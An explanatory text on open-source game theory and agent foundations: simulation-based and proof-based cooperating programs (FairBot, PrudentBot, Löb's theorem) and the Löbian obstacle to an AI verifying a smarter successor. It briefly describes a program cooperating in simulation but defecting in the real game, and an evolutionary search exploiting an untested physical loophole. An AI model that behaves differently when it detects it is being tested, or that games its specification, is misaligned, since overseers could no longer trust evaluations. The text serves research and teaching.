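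Beth could do better if her program could distinguish a simulation from the real game, because it could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. Oesterheld's program prevents this by giving the simulated opponent the same input it would receive in the game. He compares his program to tit-for-tat, with the innermost simulation as the first round of a repeated game and the real game as the last.

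The method fails with three players if each program simulates both of the others. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, every program starts 1.9 further simulations on average, so their number tends to grow, and the process has only about a 5% chance of stopping. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers having each program simulate one opponent chosen at random. This works in some games but not all. Suppose Ann wants to punish whichever of Beth and Carl defects first. If her program simulates only Beth's, and Beth's defects, Ann can't tell whether it defected first or was punishing Carl.

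Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below $\varepsilon$. If the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03, the count is two. The program then simulates all the players, including itself, with one or more numbers removed from the start of the list, so their counts are lower than its own. A program with a count of zero acts at once, so the simulations must end. Their results form a history that shows who defected first. If the programs don't store earlier results, a program in a three-player game has to run 63 simulations when its count is three, and more than a million when it is ten.

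With shared random numbers, programs of this kind can achieve in equilibrium any set of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player more than the others could limit her to. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can achieve everything that programs that compare code can. It is still unknown which equilibria simulation-based programs can reach without shared random numbers.

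### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that look for proofs about their opponents instead of running them. The simplest example, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs by encoding them as numbers. If everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

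When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, the two copies cooperate. This result is less obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so each proof seems to depend on the other. Critch reports that he got the answer wrong at first, as did all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $\vdash$ mean "Peano arithmetic proves", and let $\Box\varphi$ be the statement that Peano arithmetic has a proof of $\varphi$. The theorem is:

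$$\text{if } \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \ \text{ then } \vdash \varphi.$$

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can prove $\varphi$ itself.

To apply the theorem, let $A$ be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates with Beth's, and $B$ the statement that Beth's cooperates with Ann's.

1. Peano arithmetic can prove $\Box B \rightarrow A$ and $\Box A \rightarrow B$, because these statements simply describe what the two programs do when they find a proof.
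2. So if $A$ and $B$ are both provable, they are both true.
3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" can easily be turned into a proof of $A$ and a proof of $B$.
4. So if "$A$ and $B$" is provable, it is true, and Peano arithmetic can prove this implication.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "$A$ and $B$". Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the programs avoid an infinite regress, though the argument may look circular. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. We have just shown that $\vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$.

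1. A standard result called the diagonal lemma lets us construct a sentence that refers to its own provability. We choose a sentence $\psi$ such that $\vdash \psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$. In words, $\psi$ is equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose $\psi$ is provable. Then the equivalent statement $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$ is also provable.
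3. If $\psi$ has a proof, Peano arithmetic can check that proof, so $\Box\psi$ is provable too.
4. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of $\varphi$. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so $\vdash \Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
5. We already know that $\vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, so $\vdash \Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
6. But $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$ is equivalent to $\psi$, so Peano arithmetic has now proved $\psi$.
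7. It can therefore also prove $\Box\psi$, and by step 5 it proves $\varphi$.

The same argument doesn't prove that the FairBots defect, because finding a proof never makes a FairBot defect. CupodBot reverses FairBot's rule by defecting if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperating. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

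Critch argues that Beth's FairBot can't defect at the last moment while Ann's program cooperates. Defecting might seem to gain Beth 1 if the programs run in separate rooms and display their answers at the same time, since her answer can't affect Ann's. But if Beth's program were going to defect, Ann's could not have found a proof that it would cooperate.

### How robust the programs are

FairBot will cooperate with a version of itself written in another programming language, and often with one that uses a different proof system, because its action depends only on how the opponent behaves. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot can even cooperate with Oesterheld's program. If FairBot could prove that Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate, FairBot would cooperate. Oesterheld's program would then cooperate whether it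 copied FairBot or not. So if the program's cooperation is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem then implies that it is provable.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake and point out that nobody would infect their friends to reward a cold virus for not mutating into something worse. Their PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

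PrudentBot sometimes needs stronger axioms to find this proof. When FairBot faces a program that always defects, it defects because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. An inconsistent system could prove anything, so we can't conclude that the search fails unless we assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds this assumption as an axiom when it looks for the second proof.

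The table shows what each program does against four opponents.

| Program | Exact copy of itself | Rewritten copy | Program that always cooperates | Program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates 5% of the time |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
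| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

No program is best against every opponent, because somebody could always write one that cooperates with everything except that program.

### Proofs of limited length

By Rice's theorem, no method can determine how every possible opponent will behave, so a FairBot with no limit on its search might never stop. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating their agents as logical formulas. Critch limits the search to proofs of fewer than $k$ characters so that a computer could run FairBot, which defects if it finds no proof.

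Critch shows that two such programs still cooperate if $k$ is large enough. Let $\Box_n$ mean "has a proof of at most $n$ characters", and let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, such as "two FairBots with limit $k$ cooperate". His version of Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if } \vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \rightarrow p(k)\big), \ \text{ then } \vdash \forall k > \hat{k},\ p(k),$$

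where $\hat{k}$ is some fixed number. The function $f$ has to grow fast enough, but for proof systems designed to be easy to check, it probably only needs to grow faster than the logarithm of $k$. For FairBot, $f(k)$ is simply $k$.

Critch's proof follows the same steps as before but tracks the length of each statement. It works because a single general proof covers all values of $k$. To apply it to a particular limit, we only add a few lines containing that number, and a limit of a million takes just 20 binary digits to write. As $k$ increases, the limit soon exceeds the length of the proof. Critch also proves that any two programs, even if they aren't copies, cooperate if each one cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, allows longer proofs for longer opponents, and has a high enough limit.

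This shows that a short enough proof exists, not that a program could find it in a reasonable time. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10<sup>147</sup> strings of 100 characters, far too many to check. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also call the search computationally impractical. They proved theorems about what such programs do, without running any searches. The proofs took about 159,000 lines of code, most of it written by AI systems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

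One of their theorems solves an open problem by showing that FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when they play each other with the same limit. CupodBot is FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. In their proof system, swapping the two words turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so a program and its swapped version always take opposite actions against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so FairBot must be the one that defects.

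Simulating a program is often more practical than proving facts about it. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes proving how an arbitrary program behaves as very challenging and simulation as more intuitive, although simulation can take a long time. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network's output. In that case, FairBot would defect even if the network was going to cooperate, whereas Oesterheld's program could just run the network.

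### When a search fails

An opponent that acts on the failure of its own search for a proof is particularly hard to predict by proof. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most $k$ symbols that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding one would therefore mean that the proof system had proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, AntiBot finds nothing and defects. The statement that it defects is then true but has no proof of at most $k$ symbols. An observer with time to run the whole search could still confirm it by simulation.

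Proving that a search fails can therefore take a longer proof than the search itself allowed, so Duclaux and colleagues can't tell what FairBot does against some opponents with the same limit. One of these looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It will cooperate with FairBot, but only because its search fails. FairBot will cooperate too if it can prove within its limit that this opponent cooperates, and otherwise it will defect. Whether it can prove this depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof has to be to show that the system can't prove a contradiction in $n$ symbols or fewer.

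Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that know only roughly which opponent they face. They prove that if each player can always change what her own program does without the other noticing, knowing something about the opponent's program doesn't change the game's possible outcomes. In an experiment with eight programs, each program cooperated only if it was sufficiently confident that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if a signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared at 48%. The exact threshold depends on the choice of programs, but the experiment shows that programs can sometimes cooperate without seeing each other's full code.

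### Approving a smarter successor

A program that builds its own successor has a harder task than FairBot, which has to predict only one action. The successor may act many times, in situations the builder can't foresee. The builder can't predict exactly what a smarter successor will do (Vinge's principle), but it may still be able to prove that the successor's actions will serve the goal. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the term "Vingean reflection" for the study of reliable reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner.

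One argument for proving facts about a successor program is that testing it isn't enough. In one experiment, an evolutionary search program was set the task of designing an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A test on a simulated board would have missed this if the simulation included only the features that seemed relevant.

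Suppose a program steers a ship and must never let it run aground. It acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. It is now considering whether to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule but is much better at finding routes. The builder can't list the successor's actions, but it can reason about all of them at once:

1. Whatever action the successor takes, it will have proved that the action is safe.
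2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever action the successor takes will be safe.

If $b$ stands for an action, the two premises are

$$\forall b:\ \mathrm{Takes}(b) \rightarrow \Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall b:\ \Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(b).$$

The argument refers to the successor's actions only in statements about "every action", so the builder doesn't need to know any of the successor's routes. The builder can prove the premise about which actions the successor takes by reading its code, but to establish the premise about safety, the builder must trust the successor's proofs.

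If both programs use the same proof system, Löb's theorem prevents the builder from proving that the successor's proofs can be trusted. The builder can prove "if this action is provably safe, it is safe" only for actions it can already prove are safe. It would then have to check the successor's routes itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. It also can't prove the if-then statement for all actions at once, because Löb's theorem would then let it prove that every action is safe, including steering straight at the rocks.

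Adding "everything this system proves is true" as an axiom doesn't help. The enlarged system could prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2". By Löb's theorem it could then prove that 1 = 2, so its proofs would be worthless. The FairBots don't face this problem because their cooperation depends on finding a proof, whereas a ship's safety depends on where the rocks are.

The builder can trust proofs up to any fixed length $n$. If a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols, the builder can prove it too, and if it has none, the builder can establish this by checking every possible proof up to that length. But the obvious way to find out which case holds is to carry out the successor's entire search in advance. Critch's version of Löb's theorem is an obstacle to any single argument that covers all lengths.

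### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The simplest way around it is to give the successor a weaker proof system than the builder has. Let $S_0$ be Peano arithmetic, and let each later system $S_{n+1}$ consist of $S_n$ and the assumption that everything $S_n$ proves is true. A builder that uses $S_3$ can then trust a successor that uses $S_2$. That successor can approve one that uses $S_1$, which can approve one that uses $S_0$, where the chain ends. Each generation may be better than the last at finding proofs, but it accepts fewer assumptions, and the number of generations is fixed from the start.

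Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also built systems that avoid running down in this way, but thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to approve its successors.

In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) review this line of work and argue that standard expected-utility maximisation is a poor model of the problem, because it requires the builder to work out what the successor would do in each situation. In related work, they divide the agent into a suggester, which proposes actions and proofs, and a verifier, which allows an action only if its proof is correct. The builder then has to reason only about the verifier, even if the successor has a far cleverer suggester. But the verifier will block any action that is safe but too hard to prove safe, and the builder still needs a reason to trust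 the verifier's proof system. Fallenstein and Soares accept that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs.

Agents that trust their successors too readily can put off a task forever, a problem called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at least once, but it doesn't matter when. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will act only if it has proved that some version will press the button, so it can safely leave the job until then. If every later version reasons the same way, none of them ever presses it. A deadline solves the problem because the last version can't pass the job on, but the agent's trust in its successors then covers only a limited number of steps.

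Garrabrant and colleagues' 2016 paper on logical induction replaces proof with probability, describing a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. The probabilities behave like market prices, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true. Many simple programs trade in this market, and the prices must prevent any of them from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. If a program could detect a pattern of errors in the prices, it could keep profiting from that pattern, so such errors must eventually disappear.

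A system that meets this condition, called a logical inductor, learns to trust its own later opinions. If $P_n(\varphi)$ is the probability it gives to $\varphi$ on day $n$, and day $m$ is later, then roughly

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

For example, it may now give a distant digit of π a 10% chance of being 7. If it learned that it would later put this chance above 99%, it would immediately raise its probability to about 99%. It doesn't need to know how it will reach that conclusion, any more than the airport passenger needs to know the route. It also becomes confident that no proof of up to $n$ symbols in its proof system reaches a contradiction, even if $n$ grows very quickly from day to day.

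Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the logical inductor never treats its later probabilities as certain to be correct. The comparison with $p$ also has to be slightly blurred, because otherwise a statement such as "on day $m$ this statement will have a probability below 50%" would defeat any probability the system gave it, much as Ismael's box defeats any prediction.

In exchange, the builder gives up certainty, and the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. The method is also far too slow for practical use. Its self-trust applies to the system's own later beliefs, but the ship's builder needs to know what a different program will do before giving it control of the ship.
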